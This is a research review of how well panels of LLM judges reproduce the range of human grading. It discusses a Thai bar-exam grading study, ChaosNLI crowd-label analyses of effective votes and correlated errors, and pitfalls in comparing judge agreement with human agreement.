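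The 22 judges had an alpha of only 0.56 over all 15 answers, below even the 0.667 threshold. The high figure of 0.77 comes from three strong models. So judges can take the same side on contested answers without agreeing especially well overall.

A model could also agree with the majority but for different reasons. GPT-5.4 Mini averaged 7.83 on the contested answers, higher than B or C. In its justifications, it repeatedly marked the reasoning as wrong or incomplete, but it still gave high marks because the conclusion was right. Examiner B, by contrast, had given credit for reasoning that supported the conclusion. Mini's scores correlated at −0.21 with B's across the 15 answers.

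### Repeat runs, missing documents and exam ability

The three main judges graded all 15 answers three more times, with different random seeds. Claude was the most consistent with itself, with an alpha of 0.998 across its own runs. Gemini's alpha was 0.945, and GPT-5.4 Pro had the lowest, at 0.877. Alpha among the three judges stayed between 0.76 and 0.82, so their agreement was not due to chance in a single run. The repeated runs are weaker evidence about coverage, because a judge that always omits the minority reading is just as stable as one that always applies it.

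The judges' alpha fell from 0.77 to 0.57 when the researchers withheld the grading regulation, and to 0.47 when they withheld the reference answer. Both figures are still above the examiners' 0.36, but the drops suggest that much of the judges' agreement came from shared documents.

Examiner B wrote the reference answer to question 2, and the judges' scores on the contested answers were much closer to B's than to A's. The test without the reference answer could have helped explain why. If the judges still gave those answers 5.5 to 7, they would seem to apply a standard like B's even without B's text. If their scores fell towards A's, the reference answer would be the likelier cause. Akarajaradwong and colleagues report the change in alpha but not the direction in which the contested scores moved.

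Eight of the judges had also taken the exam, so it was possible to check whether models that scored higher judged differently. The eight models averaged 13.1 marks out of 30, against 12.0 for the human candidates. Claude 4.6 Opus and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest among the models, with 20 each, and Grok 4.1 Fast scored lowest, with 8. As judges, seven of the eight were on the majority side, including the two highest scorers and the lowest. The eighth, Qwen 3.5 Plus, fell between the two sides.

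Models that did worse on the exam themselves tended to correlate more with B and C relative to A. The relationship was weak (−0.34) and strengthened to −0.90 only when the researchers excluded Qwen 3.5 Plus, and they call it exploratory. With eight models, the safest conclusion is that greater skill at the exam did not lead any of them to side with A.

### Does examiner A apply a different reading?

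Akarajaradwong and colleagues describe A's grades as one of two coherent readings of the regulation. A also gives lower scores in general, but this seems to explain only part of the disagreement. On the 12 uncontested answers, A averaged 5.50, less than a point below B (6.25) and C (6.08). On the contested answers, A averaged 1.33, more than five points below B (6.67) and C (7.17). Adjusting every examiner's scores to the same average raises alpha only from 0.36 to 0.49.

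A scored the three contested answers, C1, C2 and C3, lower than C8 and C9, while B and C scored them higher. A being uniformly stricter on question 2 can't explain this difference, because subtracting the same amount from every score would leave their order unchanged. Something about these three answers in particular seems to have led A, but not B or C, to mark them down.

It is less clear that A applied a single rule consistently. A's comment on C1 is about the missing Section 1023/1, but the comment on C2 faults the answer for not dealing with the change being registered but not yet published, and for reaching the right conclusion "by a wrong route". The paper prints no comment from A on C3. A gave that answer a 2, which is above the "unusable" tier's limit of 1 and means "somewhat acceptable" when the conclusion is correct.

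The majority's grades for C3 do not fit the description any better. B's 6 belongs in the "acceptable" tier, and C's 6.5 falls in the gap between "acceptable" and "good". A and B were only one tier apart on C3, at the bottom of one tier and the top of the next. The dispute between "unusable" and "good" is clear only on C1 and C2.

The raters may not have agreed on what the answers contained. Claude credited C2 with relying on good faith under Section 1023/1, while Gemini listed that section as missing. Rater A thought C2 ignored the distinction between registration and publication, but GPT-5.4 Pro gave it credit for citing that distinction. In the published translation, C1 cites only Section 66 by number, although Rater A and all three main judges described it as using Section 1023. They may have recognised the substance of that section in the argument about publication. Some of the disagreement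 could still come from misreading the essays rather than from different views of the rubric.

The regulation also may not permit A's grade. It requires examiners to score each issue separately when a question contains several, and question 2 has two parts worth five marks each. Section 1023/1 matters only to part (a). If an examiner considers part (a) unusable and part (b) good, the tiers give at most half a mark for the first and 3.5 to 4 for the second, or about 4 in all. A total of 1 would require part (b) to be nearly worthless too, and A's comment on C1 gives no reason to think it was. Perhaps A had another objection, or treated the question as a single issue.

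So A's strict view of the missing section is a plausible minority reading, but there is little evidence that A held it consistently. *SoK* (Nagl, 2026), a survey of ways to grade legal answers, describes a similar consistency requirement in German examination law, under which examiners may set their own standards for a question but must apply them equally to every script. A graded only five of the 50 answers to question 2. If A graded the other 45 and explained each score, it would be much clearer whether A follows a rule.

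### Majority reading, compromise or narrow range

Akarajaradwong and colleagues conclude that the judges converge on the majority reading. The main judges' scores on C1 fit that conclusion poorly. Examiner A treated the missing section as fatal, while B and C still placed the answer in the "good" tier. The judges did neither and lowered the answer by one tier for the omission. Their scores of 5.5, 6 and 5.5 are closer to the three examiners' average of 5.3 than to B's 7 or C's 8.

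On C2, Claude and GPT-5.4 Pro gave the same score as B and C, while Gemini stayed at 5.5. On C3, Gemini matched B and the others were half a point lower. The main judges therefore seem to apply their own standard on C1 and mostly the majority's standard on C2 and C3.

Across the nine scores, the judges differ from the examiners' median by 0.7 points on average and from the examiners' mean by 0.9. These distances are too similar to show whether the judges converged on the majority reading or compromised between the readings. Their scores differ from examiner A's by 4.6 points on average, so these three judges did not adopt the minority reading.

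The wider panel is mixed as well. On the contested answers, B and C averaged 6.9, and all three examiners averaged 5.1. Fourteen of the 26 judges were clearly nearer to 6.9, seven were nearer to 5.1, and four, including Claude 4.6 Opus and GPT-5.4 Pro, were almost exactly halfway. The remaining judge, Nano, was nearest to A.

"Compromise" here describes only where the scores fall. No judge knew the examiners' grades, so none could have deliberately aimed for a score between them. Scoring the two parts separately could also produce a middle score. If the reasoning was somewhat acceptable on part (a) and good on part (b), the total would be between 4.5 and 6.5, which includes all three judges' scores for C1. But the judges' written justifications don't show this calculation, and they were instructed to choose a single tier for the whole answer.

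Another possibility is that the judges avoid extreme scores. Claude averaged 6.00 on the contested answers and 5.92 on the rest, and the other two main judges show equally little difference. A judge that gave every essay a 6 without reading it would be classified as siding with the majority. A restricted range of scores can also affect the classification. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave each of the 15 answers either 3.5 or 7.5, and it was placed in the middle group because its contested scores were two 3.5s and one 7.5.

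But a narrow range cannot be the whole explanation for the main judges. Each of them scored all three contested answers above C8 and C9. B and C also ordered the answers this way, while A did the opposite. The judges agree with the majority about which answers are better, but they score C1 lower than the majority does. A benchmark that only ranks answers would come close to the majority's verdict, but the difference in scores would matter if a pass mark of 6 or 7 decided the outcome.

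### Counting coverage by answer or by judge

The paper's main claim is that no judge reproduced A's reading, but GPT-5.4 Nano came close. It gave C2 a 1.0, as A did, and C3 a 0.5, stricter than A's 2. In its justifications, it named the missing section and placed the reasoning in the "unusable" tier. On C1, where A's objection to the omission is best documented, Nano gave 5.5. In one place, the paper describes Nano as the only judge to take the minority reading.

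At least two of the three contested answers received a very low score from some judge on the panel, but no judge applied A's standard to all three. Because a reading has to be applied consistently, checking whether a single judge applied it to all the answers is a better test of coverage than checking the scores for each answer separately. Checking each answer separately is still useful for a benchmark meant to flag essays that could receive a very low mark.

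The headline count of "22 against none" also depends on applying a looser standard to the majority side than to the minority side. The 22 judges on the majority side had averages inside the range set by B and C or within one point of it. By the same rule, Nano is on A's side. If an average must fall inside the examiners' range, the count is 16 for the majority and none for the minority. The imbalance is large under either rule.

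Nano would be a poor stand-in for examiner A, because its scores over all 15 answers had a correlation of only 0.22 with A's. Adding Nano to a benchmark to represent strict examiners would mostly add noise.

### Choosing judges by agreement with humans

Developers often pick the LLM judge that agrees best with a group of human graders. Akarajaradwong and colleagues argue that this must filter out the minority reading. Two of their three examiners hold the majority view, so a judge that shared the view of the third, examiner A, would agree less with the panel's average and would not be chosen.

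The study does not show this happening, because nobody selected its judges for agreement. The three main judges were chosen in advance for variety, and the paper reports every judge in the wider panel, so the imbalance did not come from selecting judges that agree.

Whether selection would make it worse depends on how developers measure agreement. If a judge gives an answer the score x, and the examiners give h₁, h₂ and h₃ with a mean of h̄, then

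Σ(x − hᵢ)² = 3(x − h̄)² + Σ(hᵢ − h̄)²

The second term is the same for every judge, so the judge with the smallest squared gaps is nearest the mean. On C1, C2 and C3 the means are about 5.3, 5.0 and 4.8, and no examiner gave any of those answers a score between 3 and 5.9. Selecting for small squared gaps therefore favours a compromise that no examiner supports. If judges are selected for small absolute gaps instead, the favoured score is the median, which is 7, 7 and 6 on these answers and matches B's scores exactly.

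Suppose developers had three candidate judges, each a perfect copy of one examiner, and correlated each judge's scores with the examiners' pooled scores on all 15 answers.

| Candidate | Correlation with mean | Correlation with median | Average squared gap from mean | Average squared gap from median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of A | 0.89 | 0.61 | 3.64 | 6.87 |
| Copy of B | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.40 |
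| Copy of C | 0.77 | 0.87 | 1.38 | 0.62 |

The copy of A has the highest correlation with the mean, even though A is the dissenter. A's scores are spread about twice as widely as B's or C's, so they affect more strongly which answers get a high or low average. On the other three measures, the copy of A ranks last. The claim that selection removes the minority reading "by construction" is therefore right for a median target and for the size of the gaps, but wrong for correlation with the mean.

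The published correlations can also be used to estimate how well each real judge correlates with the examiners' mean. Gemini 3 Flash had the highest correlation, about 0.85, followed by Kimi K2.6 with about 0.83. On the contested answers, Gemini's average score was 6.17, which was nearer the majority, and Kimi's was 5.17, almost exactly the mean of all three examiners. A faithful copy of examiner A would have had a higher correlation than either. In this study, selecting by correlation would have missed the minority reading because no such judge was available, not because the method rejected one.

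Pooling human scores causes a related problem when developers report results. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) examines LLM judges of software-engineering texts such as code summaries. It finds that when human raters disagree, comparison with a pooled human label often makes the LLM judges appear to match or surpass humans. Nagl recommends accepting a set of grades when several are defensible, and cites work in which judges selected by comparison with a forced single label performed up to 31% worse.

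### Limits, replies and later use

The evidence about the minority reading comes from three answers to one question, graded by one dissenting examiner under one regulation. Testing 26 judges does not enlarge that sample, and the judges are not 26 independent trials because the models have similar training. Disagreement this large isn't rare among law graders. Nagl reports a German mock exam in which 15 or 16 people graded each script, and the highest and lowest grades were on average 6.5 points apart on an 18-point scale. A study with that many examiners could show whether A's view is common by checking whether several of them independently gave C1 a very low mark for the same reason.

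Claude 4.6 Opus, one of the main judges, also graded its own work, since it was among the five candidates whose answers all three examiners graded. Examiner B gave its answer to question 2 a 7, and only C1 and C2 received that score from B, so one of those two contested answers is Claude's. The other two main judges gave similar scores, so the overall result doesn't depend on Claude's self-grading, but a repeat of the study should avoid self-grading.

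Nobody seems to have repeated the study with new examiners. Nagl cites it as evidence that judges side with the majority, and argues that agreement within a panel does not show that the panel agrees with the examiners. He also distinguishes this kind of dispute from one over an unusual but defensible route to an answer. In BenGER, a benchmark of German case solutions that he helped develop, results reached by a different route from the reference solution were among the main sources of disagreement between the judge and human graders.

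*CulturalRiddles* (2026), a benchmark of riddles from many communities, found a similar result outside law. Its two LLM judges agreed closely and shared about two-thirds of their errors. Each rejected 25–29% of valid answers that differed from the expected one, compared with about 5% of answers that human annotators had labelled simply correct. This is evidence that judges can be too narrow in the same way, though it concerns which answers they accept rather than how they interpret a rubric.

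*NitiBench+* (Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot, 2026) uses the same three main judges and the same regulation to rank 33 models, including much newer ones such as Claude Fable 5.2, on questions from Thai court decisions. It takes the median of the judges' scores and relies on the bar-exam study for evidence that the panel agrees with human examiners. It scores each part of a question separately, which follows the regulation more closely than one score for the whole answer did.

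The treatment of missing citations matters there too. Gemma 4 31B, answering from memory, scored 3.68 out of 10 although its citations matched the court's poorly (0.30 on a scale from 0 to 1). An examiner who treats a missing decisive section as fatal might score such answers much lower. The median rule would give C1, C2 and C3 scores of 5.5, 7 and 5.5, but only the score for C2 is one that any of the examiners gave.

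## Studies with a hundred human labels per item

Three Thai examiners are too few to show whether examiner A's strictness about the missing section is rare or common among law graders. Some datasets collect labels from about a hundred people per item, which shows how common each answer is. But those people are crowd workers choosing between two or three labels, not experts marking essays.

### ChaosNLI

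Two large studies of judge panels use ChaosNLI, a dataset with 100 human labels for each of 4,645 items. Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020) collected the labels for *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions*, using items from three older datasets. Items from SNLI and MNLI pair a short text with a statement, and annotators say whether the text makes the statement definitely correct (entailment), definitely incorrect (contradiction) or neither (neutral). Items from AlphaNLI give the beginning and end of a story, and annotators pick the more likely of two explanations for what happened in between.

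One SNLI text describes a person gliding at sunrise with a huge parachute. Of 100 workers, 50 chose entailment for the statement that the person is falling to safety, and 50 chose neutral. Both labels are defensible, since parachutes bring people down safely but the text mentions no danger. Another text describes a woman on a bench wearing headphones. For the statement that she is listening to music, 93 workers chose neutral and seven chose entailment.

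Three of the five people who originally labelled the headphones item had chosen entailment, so the majority among a few annotators can differ from the majority in a larger crowd. The larger crowd's majority label differed from the original one on 25% of the SNLI items and 32% of the MNLI items. These rates are high partly because Nie and colleagues chose items on which only three of the five original annotators had agreed, and an ordinary test set would contain fewer such items.

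The human label distribution is the share of people who chose each label. With it, a researcher can check how often, if at all, a label that 30% of people chose appears among a panel's votes. The shares are also reproducible. When Nie and colleagues had a separate crowd give another 100 labels to 200 items from each dataset, the two crowds' shares were close, and their majority labels matched on 97% of AlphaNLI items, 94% of SNLI items and 86% of MNLI items.

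But the share of workers who chose a label is only indirect evidence of how they read the item. Workers typically spent 10 to 13 seconds on an item and gave no reasons, and the shares do not show whether the people who chose neutral on one item had anything in common with those who chose it on the next. Some labels are also mistakes. The average worker was right about 92% of the time on hidden test items with a clear answer, so mistakes could explain all seven votes for entailment on the headphones item, but not all 50 votes on the parachute item.

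### Nine judges, about two effective votes

Kohli's nine judges labelled 1,000 items from each of the three datasets, drawn equally from the items on which people disagreed least, moderately and most. Kohli counted a label as an error if it differed from the human majority label, then measured how strongly the errors of each of the 36 pairs of judges were correlated. The average correlation on MNLI was 0.391.

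A formula from survey statistics turns this correlation into effective votes, the number of independent voters that would carry as much information as the panel. With k judges and an average error correlation of r,

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

Nine judges with a correlation of 0.391 are equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391) = 9/4.128, or 2.18, independent votes. The figure would be nine if the judges were uncorrelated and one if they were identical. Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise it above 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

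| | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panel alpha, nine judges | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| Panel's agreement with the human majority | 72.0% | 77.7% | 88.7% |
| Effective votes, nine judges | 2.18 | 2.35 | 2.48 |
| Effective votes, ten simulated people | 5.79 | 4.78 | 4.03 |

The simulated people are random draws from the human labels, ten per item. They are as independent as raters can be, but they provide well under ten effective votes because everyone is more likely to depart from the majority label on an item that divides people. By the same formula, nine such people would count as about 5.5 effective votes on MNLI and 3.9 on AlphaNLI. These figures are fairer targets for the nine judges than nine effective votes, and the judges fall far below them.

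Using models from different companies helped little. The most strongly correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.603. Rewording the prompt or reversing the order of the labels left the number of effective votes on MNLI at about 2.2, and asking the judges to reason step by step lowered it to 1.94. On RewardBench, where judges choose the better of two chatbot responses and each pair has a fixed right answer, the panel had 1.99 effective votes.

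All three panel alphas are below 0.667, the lower of the customary thresholds. The judges' departures from the majority still overlapped heavily, so alphas this low don't show that a panel is varied.

All nine judges agreed on 319 of the MNLI items, but their label matched the human majority on only 90.9% of these. If the judges had been independent, as the Condorcet theorem assumes, it would have matched on more than 99.9%.

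### When the "error" is a minority label

Kohli counts every minority label as an error, so if ten judges split 60–30–10 on an item, exactly as people did, four of them would be counted wrong. All nine judges missed the majority label on 51 MNLI items. On average, 35.3% of people had chosen the label that the panel gave on these items. On 22 of the 51, the "majority" label was only the most common one and had less than half the votes. Many of these joint errors therefore look more like a panel agreeing with a large minority of people than getting an easy question wrong.

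The LLM judges also seem more likely than people to decide that a text contradicts a statement. In 26 of the 51 cases, they chose contradiction where people preferred entailment or neutral, although contradiction was the majority label on only 16.5% of all the items.

Disagreement within the panel correlated only weakly with disagreement among people (a rank correlation of 0.30 on MNLI), so a split among the judges is a poor guide to which items divide people. Inoshita, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty*, found a similarly weak correlation within single models. They had four models label the emotions in 2,000 Reddit comments 40 times each, and the spread of a model's answers correlated at only 0.20 to 0.24 with the spread of the human labels. Each comment had three to five human annotators, which makes the human spread noisy and probably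 lowers the correlation.

Kohli also compared the panel's votes with the human label shares, using a distance that runs from 0 for identical shares to 1 for shares with no label in common. The average distance was 0.19 on the items that divided people least and 0.35 on those that divided them most. Kohli takes this as a sign that the judges converge on one label when people are split. That is plausible, but some of the increase would occur with any nine raters. The votes of nine people drawn at random would be an average distance of 0.17 from a 60–30–10 split, and much closer to the human shares on an item where nearly everyone agrees.

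A panel can look much better when its distance from human annotators is compared with the distance between humans. *LLM Analysis of 150+ Years of German Parliamentary Debates on Migration* (2025) used the same distance measure for a text-labelling task. On the detailed labels, it reports a distance of 0.49 between an ensemble of models and the human annotators, and 0.45 between two halves of the annotators. When the labels were merged into broader groups, the gap was wider, at 0.32 against 0.19.

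### Comparing 32 judges with the whole distribution

Li and colleagues had 32 LLM judges, including recent models such as Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash, label 1,000 items per dataset. They compared the panel's vote shares with the human vote shares instead of using the majority label. Their main result is how many randomly chosen people it would take to match the human shares as closely as the panel does.

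The calculation uses two quantities:

- E is the panel's error. For each item, take the gap between the panel's share and the human share for every label, square the gaps and add them up. E is the average over items.
- J is the probability that two people drawn at random give an item different labels, again averaged over items. It is also the error to expect from one randomly chosen person.

Averaging more people brings their shares closer to the crowd's, so the expected error of m random people is J/m. The panel therefore has the same expected error as J/E random people. Li and colleagues obtained values of 2.30 for MNLI, 3.75 for SNLI and 3.45 for AlphaNLI. Adding an unlimited number of similar judges would raise these figures only to 2.39, 3.99 and 3.66.

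It is tempting to conclude that a panel worth two or three people must contain two or three viewpoints. The item with the 60–30–10 split shows why that doesn't follow. For this item,

J = 1 − (0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1²) = 0.54

If all 32 judges choose the majority label,

E = (1 − 0.6)² + 0.3² + 0.1² = 0.26

The panel is then worth 0.54/0.26, or about 2.1 people, even though no judge gave either of the two labels that together account for 40% of people's choices. A single random person does worse than this panel on average, because that person often chooses a minority label and so disagrees with most people. A panel that gave 80% of its votes to the most common label and 20% to the second would be worth nine people, while a panel unanimous for the second label would be worth only 0.6.

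The figure also depends on how divided the people are. Always giving the majority label is worth 19 people on a two-label item that splits 95–5, and one person on an item that splits 50–50. So the lower figure for MNLI does not by itself mean the judges covered human labels worse there.

J also sets an upper limit on human alpha, which can be compared with the panel alphas. The disagreement expected by chance cannot exceed two thirds with three labels or one half with two, so human alpha is at most 0.32 on MNLI, 0.49 on SNLI and 0.67 on AlphaNLI. Kohli's nine judges, on items drawn in the same way, had alphas of 0.55, 0.55 and 0.58 respectively. The judges therefore agreed more than people on MNLI and SNLI. On AlphaNLI they probably agreed less, since its two labels are about equally common and human alpha should be close to the limit. They still had fewer effective votes than people on AlphaNLI,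 so a panel can disagree more than a human group and contain less independent information.

### What a majority-only panel would score

To interpret 2.30, 3.75 and 3.45, readers need to know what a panel would score on the same items if it always gave the majority label. Neither paper reports that score. Li and colleagues built an artificial judge that always returns the majority label, but used it only to study the direction of the models' errors. Under Kohli's method, such a judge makes no errors, so there is no correlation to calculate.

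The published figures allow a rough estimate. On AlphaNLI, let q be the average share of people who reject the majority label. A majority-only panel then has an error of 2q − J, and J is 0.166. The simulated people supply the missing value of q. Their 4.03 effective votes imply an error correlation r of 0.165, and with two labels

J = 2q(1 − q)(1 − r)

This gives a q of about 0.11 and an error of about 0.058, so always giving the majority label would be worth about 2.9 people. The same method gives only a range for the other datasets, because the published figures don't show how people who didn't choose the majority label split between the other two.

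| | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 judges, J/E | 2.30 | 3.75 | 3.45 |
| Always the majority label, estimated | 1.0 to 2.6 | 1.8 to 3.2 | about 2.9 |

On SNLI and AlphaNLI, the real panel seems to come closer to the human shares than a majority-only panel would, so some of its judges must be giving minority labels on items where people also give them. On MNLI, a panel with no minority coverage might produce the same figure as the real panel.

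Even the better results are weak evidence that the judges cover the range of human readings. When an item has only two possible labels, a judge that would otherwise choose the majority label can only err by choosing the minority one. Such errors may bring the panel's label shares closer to the crowd's by accident. The shares also don't show whether any judge chose minority labels for a consistent reason.

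Li and colleagues repeated the comparison, with a partly different panel, on 1,000 online comments from the Civil Comments dataset that at least 50 people each had labeled as toxic or not. The comments came in equal numbers from five bands, ranging from those that few people found toxic to those that nearly everyone did. The 32 judges were worth only 1.49 people. If the share of people who found a comment toxic is spread evenly between 0 and 1, always siding with the majority would be worth 2.0 people, so this panel probably did worse. The majority vote of the five individually most accurate judges matched the human majority on only 68.5% of comments. The judges would produce this pattern if they shared a threshold for toxicity that differed from the crowd's, but the study did not test for this.

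### Diversity and closeness to people

Li and colleagues report a second, larger number of people for the same panels: 4.24 on MNLI, 6.46 on SNLI, 6.50 on AlphaNLI and 2.84 on Civil Comments. This number comes from a "spectral" size, which measures how varied the judges' deviations from the human shares are. The calculation squares the similarity between each pair of judges' deviations and averages the squares. A lower average gives a larger size, which a simulation then converts into a number of random people.

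Spectral diversity does not measure how far the judges are from the human shares, and its squaring step hides whether two judges err in the same direction or in opposite directions. Li and colleagues construct an example with four judges and four items on which people split 50–50. In one panel, the judges form two pairs, and the judges within each pair give identical answers. In the other, the judges within each pair always give opposite answers. Both panels have the same spectral diversity, but the panel with opposite answers reproduces the 50–50 split on every item and has an error of zero, while the panel with identical answers has an error of 0.25.

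The two measures sometimes agree. When Li and colleagues ranked thousands of smaller panels by each measure, the rankings correlated at 0.96 or more on MNLI but only at 0.22 to 0.42 on AlphaNLI. J/E is more relevant to coverage, because a panel can be diverse merely by making many different mistakes.

Diversity is still useful for choosing judges. A natural panel of five would be the judges that agree best with the human majority. On SNLI, these included Gemini 3.1 Pro, the most accurate, and Qwen3.8 Max. When Li and colleagues replaced those two with Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.2, which ranked 30th and last of the 32 judges, the panel's agreement with the majority rose slightly, from 86.9% to 87.1%. Its spectral size grew by 56% and its J/E by 31%, from about 2.5 people to 3.3.

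The same approach worked for panels of five and seven on all four datasets. Swapping at most two judges raised spectral size by 25–56% and J/E by 11–33%, and slightly improved accuracy each time. Picking the individually best judges had filled the panels with models that made the same errors. Limiting panels of nine to one judge per company barely changed spectral size compared with random panels.

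Li and colleagues measured these gains on the same items they used to choose the swaps, so the gains may be smaller on new items. The method also needs many human labels per item, which most benchmarks do not have. With only five labels per item as the reference, the full panel's spectral size on MNLI would have been about 3.4 instead of 4.2.

### Shared errors on questions with right answers

When models depart from the majority in the same way on ChaosNLI, their shared answer may be a defensible minority view. This is less likely on multiple-choice exam questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models on one public leaderboard and 349 on another. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on the first leaderboard and 42% on the second, compared with the 33% and 13% expected from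 random guessing among the wrong options.

More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. Upgrading all of a benchmark's judges may therefore make the panel right more often but its errors more alike. Kim and colleagues also used some of the models to judge the others. Each judge overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, because it accepted wrong answers it would also have given.

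Their third dataset is closer to rubric grading. Twenty models rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions, and Kim and colleagues rated 450 of the pairs by hand. Deviations from the human ratings had a correlation of about 0.65 between typical models from different companies. But each pair had only one human rating, so an unusual rating would make all the models appear to err together. The hundred labels per item in ChaosNLI were meant to avoid this problem.

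Unanimous verdicts can still be informative when judges' errors are correlated. *SynthAVE* (Scarinci, Negri and colleagues, 2026) had seven models with three prompts each check whether a product listing supports a claim such as "colour: silver". The error correlation was 0.36, making the 21 judges equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes, much like the panels on ChaosNLI. When an expert checked 100 of the labels on which all 21 judges agreed, none needed changing. A listing that contains the words "silver finish" clearly supports the claim, and the judges' lack of independence hardly matters if nearly all of them can read it correctly. On ChaosNLI, where the text often leaves more room for interpretation, about one unanimous verdict in eleven went against the human majority.

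### Does reasoning help models anticipate disagreement?

A judge that reasons before answering might notice that an item has two readings. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (Ni, Fan and colleagues, 2025) tests whether reasoning helps models predict how people will split. The data were posts labelled for hate speech or emotion and pairs of chatbot responses rated for helpfulness. The models were given the annotators' guidelines and told to consider possible disagreement.

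The results depended on how the models had learned to reason. The reasoning models from the DeepSeek-R1 series were trained by rewarding answers that a program can verify, as in mathematics and coding. On the items that divided people most, they predicted the split better than comparable chat models in only 18% of 50 matched comparisons. Asking the chat models to reason step by step improved their predictions in 70% of comparisons.

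To see why, Ni and colleagues read the models' reasoning on 40 items where a reasoning model and a chat model made different predictions. In 85% of them, the reasoning model focused on the guidelines and assumed that everyone would apply them in the same way, while the chat model considered people's different backgrounds. If judges treat a rubric as the reasoning model treated the guidelines, they will tend to look for one correct application and miss that qualified people apply it differently. The sample is small, and models newer than these, which date from early 2025, may behave differently.

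The form of the answer mattered even more. Asking a model directly what share of people would choose a label gave better predictions than asking ten times for the most likely label and counting the answers. On the most divisive items, the direct question gave the better prediction in 98% of comparisons. So a model may be able to predict fairly well how people disagree, even though its single label never shows this. A panel of such models can then leave out a minority reading that its members could have described.

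Li and colleagues found a hint of the same pattern when they changed the order of the options. Most labels stayed the same, but when a judge switched away from the majority label on an MNLI or SNLI item, its new label was the second most common choice among people at least 90% of the time.

Chen, Hull and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling the Effect of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, looked at this hidden information more directly by reading the probabilities that seven open reasoning models assigned to each ChaosNLI label. In 19 of 21 combinations of model and dataset, reasoning moved the probabilities closer to the shares of human annotators who chose each label. This may not conflict with the poor results for reasoning models in Ni and colleagues, who compared models with different training rather than the same model before and after reasoning.

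Chen and colleagues then gave one model's written reasoning to another. On MNLI, the reasoning text accounted for over 99% of the variation in how often the top answer matched the human majority. The model reading the text accounted for 83% of the variation in distance from the shares of people who chose each label. So reasoning mostly determines which label ranks first, and a panel that records one label per judge keeps only that top label. This may be why step-by-step reasoning made the nine judges' errors more alike.

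### From inference labels to rubric grades

Choosing between entailment and neutral resembles rubric grading because both can involve an open standard. People can defend different thresholds for "definitely correct", just as they can for "good" reasoning in the Thai regulation. Benchmarks that ask judges for a pass or fail, or for the better of two answers, also use forced choices.

Judges grading the Thai essays numerically could give 5.5 when the examiners gave 1, 7 and 8. ChaosNLI has no label halfway between entailment and neutral, so its results cannot show how often judges compromise between readings. They may also exaggerate small differences between raters, because two people just on either side of a threshold must choose different labels.

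The judges and the crowd also had different instructions. The workers read plain descriptions such as "definitely correct", while the judges saw only the technical terms "entailment", "neutral" and "contradiction". Kohli chose these terms because they appear in models' training data, but that data may also include the original SNLI and MNLI labels, which have been public for years. The larger crowd overturned many of those labels. If the models learned the original labels, they could all disagree with the new majority without having interpreted the sentences in the same way. Neither study tests for this.

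Most importantly, the ChaosNLI labels come from crowd workers who spent a few seconds on each item, not from qualified raters with a rubric. Training and a shared rubric might remove many of the disagreements in ChaosNLI, and might leave or create others that come from professional judgement. The experiments show that judges from different companies can depart from human opinion in the same ways even when their alpha is modest. Measuring how often that happens on graded essays or advice would require data that ChaosNLI lacks, in which many qualified people score the same long answers and give their reasons.

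## Comparisons of judge agreement with human agreement

A hundred human labels per item is too expensive for most benchmarks, but many have two or more people grade a sample of long answers against a rubric. That is enough to compare how closely the LLM judges agree with one another, how closely a judge agrees with a person, and how closely two people agree.

### What the three figures imply

In the example where 70% of cooks count total time and 30% count working time, two cooks picked at random give a contested recipe the same grade 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). The table compares three panels on contested recipes only.

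| Panel | Two judges agree | Judge and cook agree | Two cooks agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% of judges count total time, 30% working time | 58% | 58% | 58% |
| All judges count total time | 100% | 70% | 58% |
| All judges count steps, which gives the majority grade on half the recipes | 100% | 50% | 58% |

A judge that always gives the majority human grade agrees with a randomly chosen person more often than another person would. So if LLM judges agree closely with one another, but agree with people less than people agree among themselves, they are probably applying a standard of their own rather than the majority's.

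Three equal agreement rates are consistent with the judges covering the range of human readings, but do not show that they do. Judges that graded each contested recipe at random, with a 70% chance of giving the majority grade, would also score 58% in every column, even though none of their grades would be based on a reading.

### Why an average of raters is an easier target

Researchers often score a judge against the average of several raters, but score the raters against one another in pairs. This favours the judge because averaging cancels some of the raters' individual quirks and slips. If a judge correlates at r_JH with a typical rater, and raters correlate at r_HH with each other, the judge's correlation with the average of n raters is

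r_JH × √(n / (1 + (n − 1) r_HH))

*The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the result depends on whether judges are compared with individual raters or with their average. On one rubric, the judges correlated at 0.418 with individual raters, who correlated at 0.474 with each other. As the formula predicts, the same judges correlated at 0.519 with the average of three raters, so they seemed to agree with the humans more than the humans agreed with each other.

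A fair comparison scores one held-out human rater and the judge against the average of the other raters. The human is ahead again, with a score of about 0.55 compared with about 0.49 for the judge.

The mismatch still appears in recent work. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) compares its judges with labels pooled from five experts, but compares the experts with one another in pairs. One judge's kappa with the pooled labels was 0.82, and the kappas between pairs of experts ranged from 0.82 to 0.91. The paper calls the judge's agreement comparable to the experts'. But pooled labels are easier to match than a single expert's, so the judge probably agrees less with individual experts than they agree with one another.

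*EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a benchmark of undesirable behaviour in AI systems, compares the judge's agreement with individual annotators to the annotators' agreement with each other. Six annotators labelled 90 responses, with two annotators per response. The judge's kappa with annotators was 0.71, close to the 0.76 between annotators.

### Five judges and three raters on Indian-language answers

Mukherjee and colleagues tested 42 judges, 27 of them specially trained or prompted variants. Only five, including GPT-4, Grok 4 and DeepSeek-R1, graded the benchmark that has three separate human ratings per item. That benchmark consists of 1,182 answers in eight Indian languages to questions about health, finance and everyday life.

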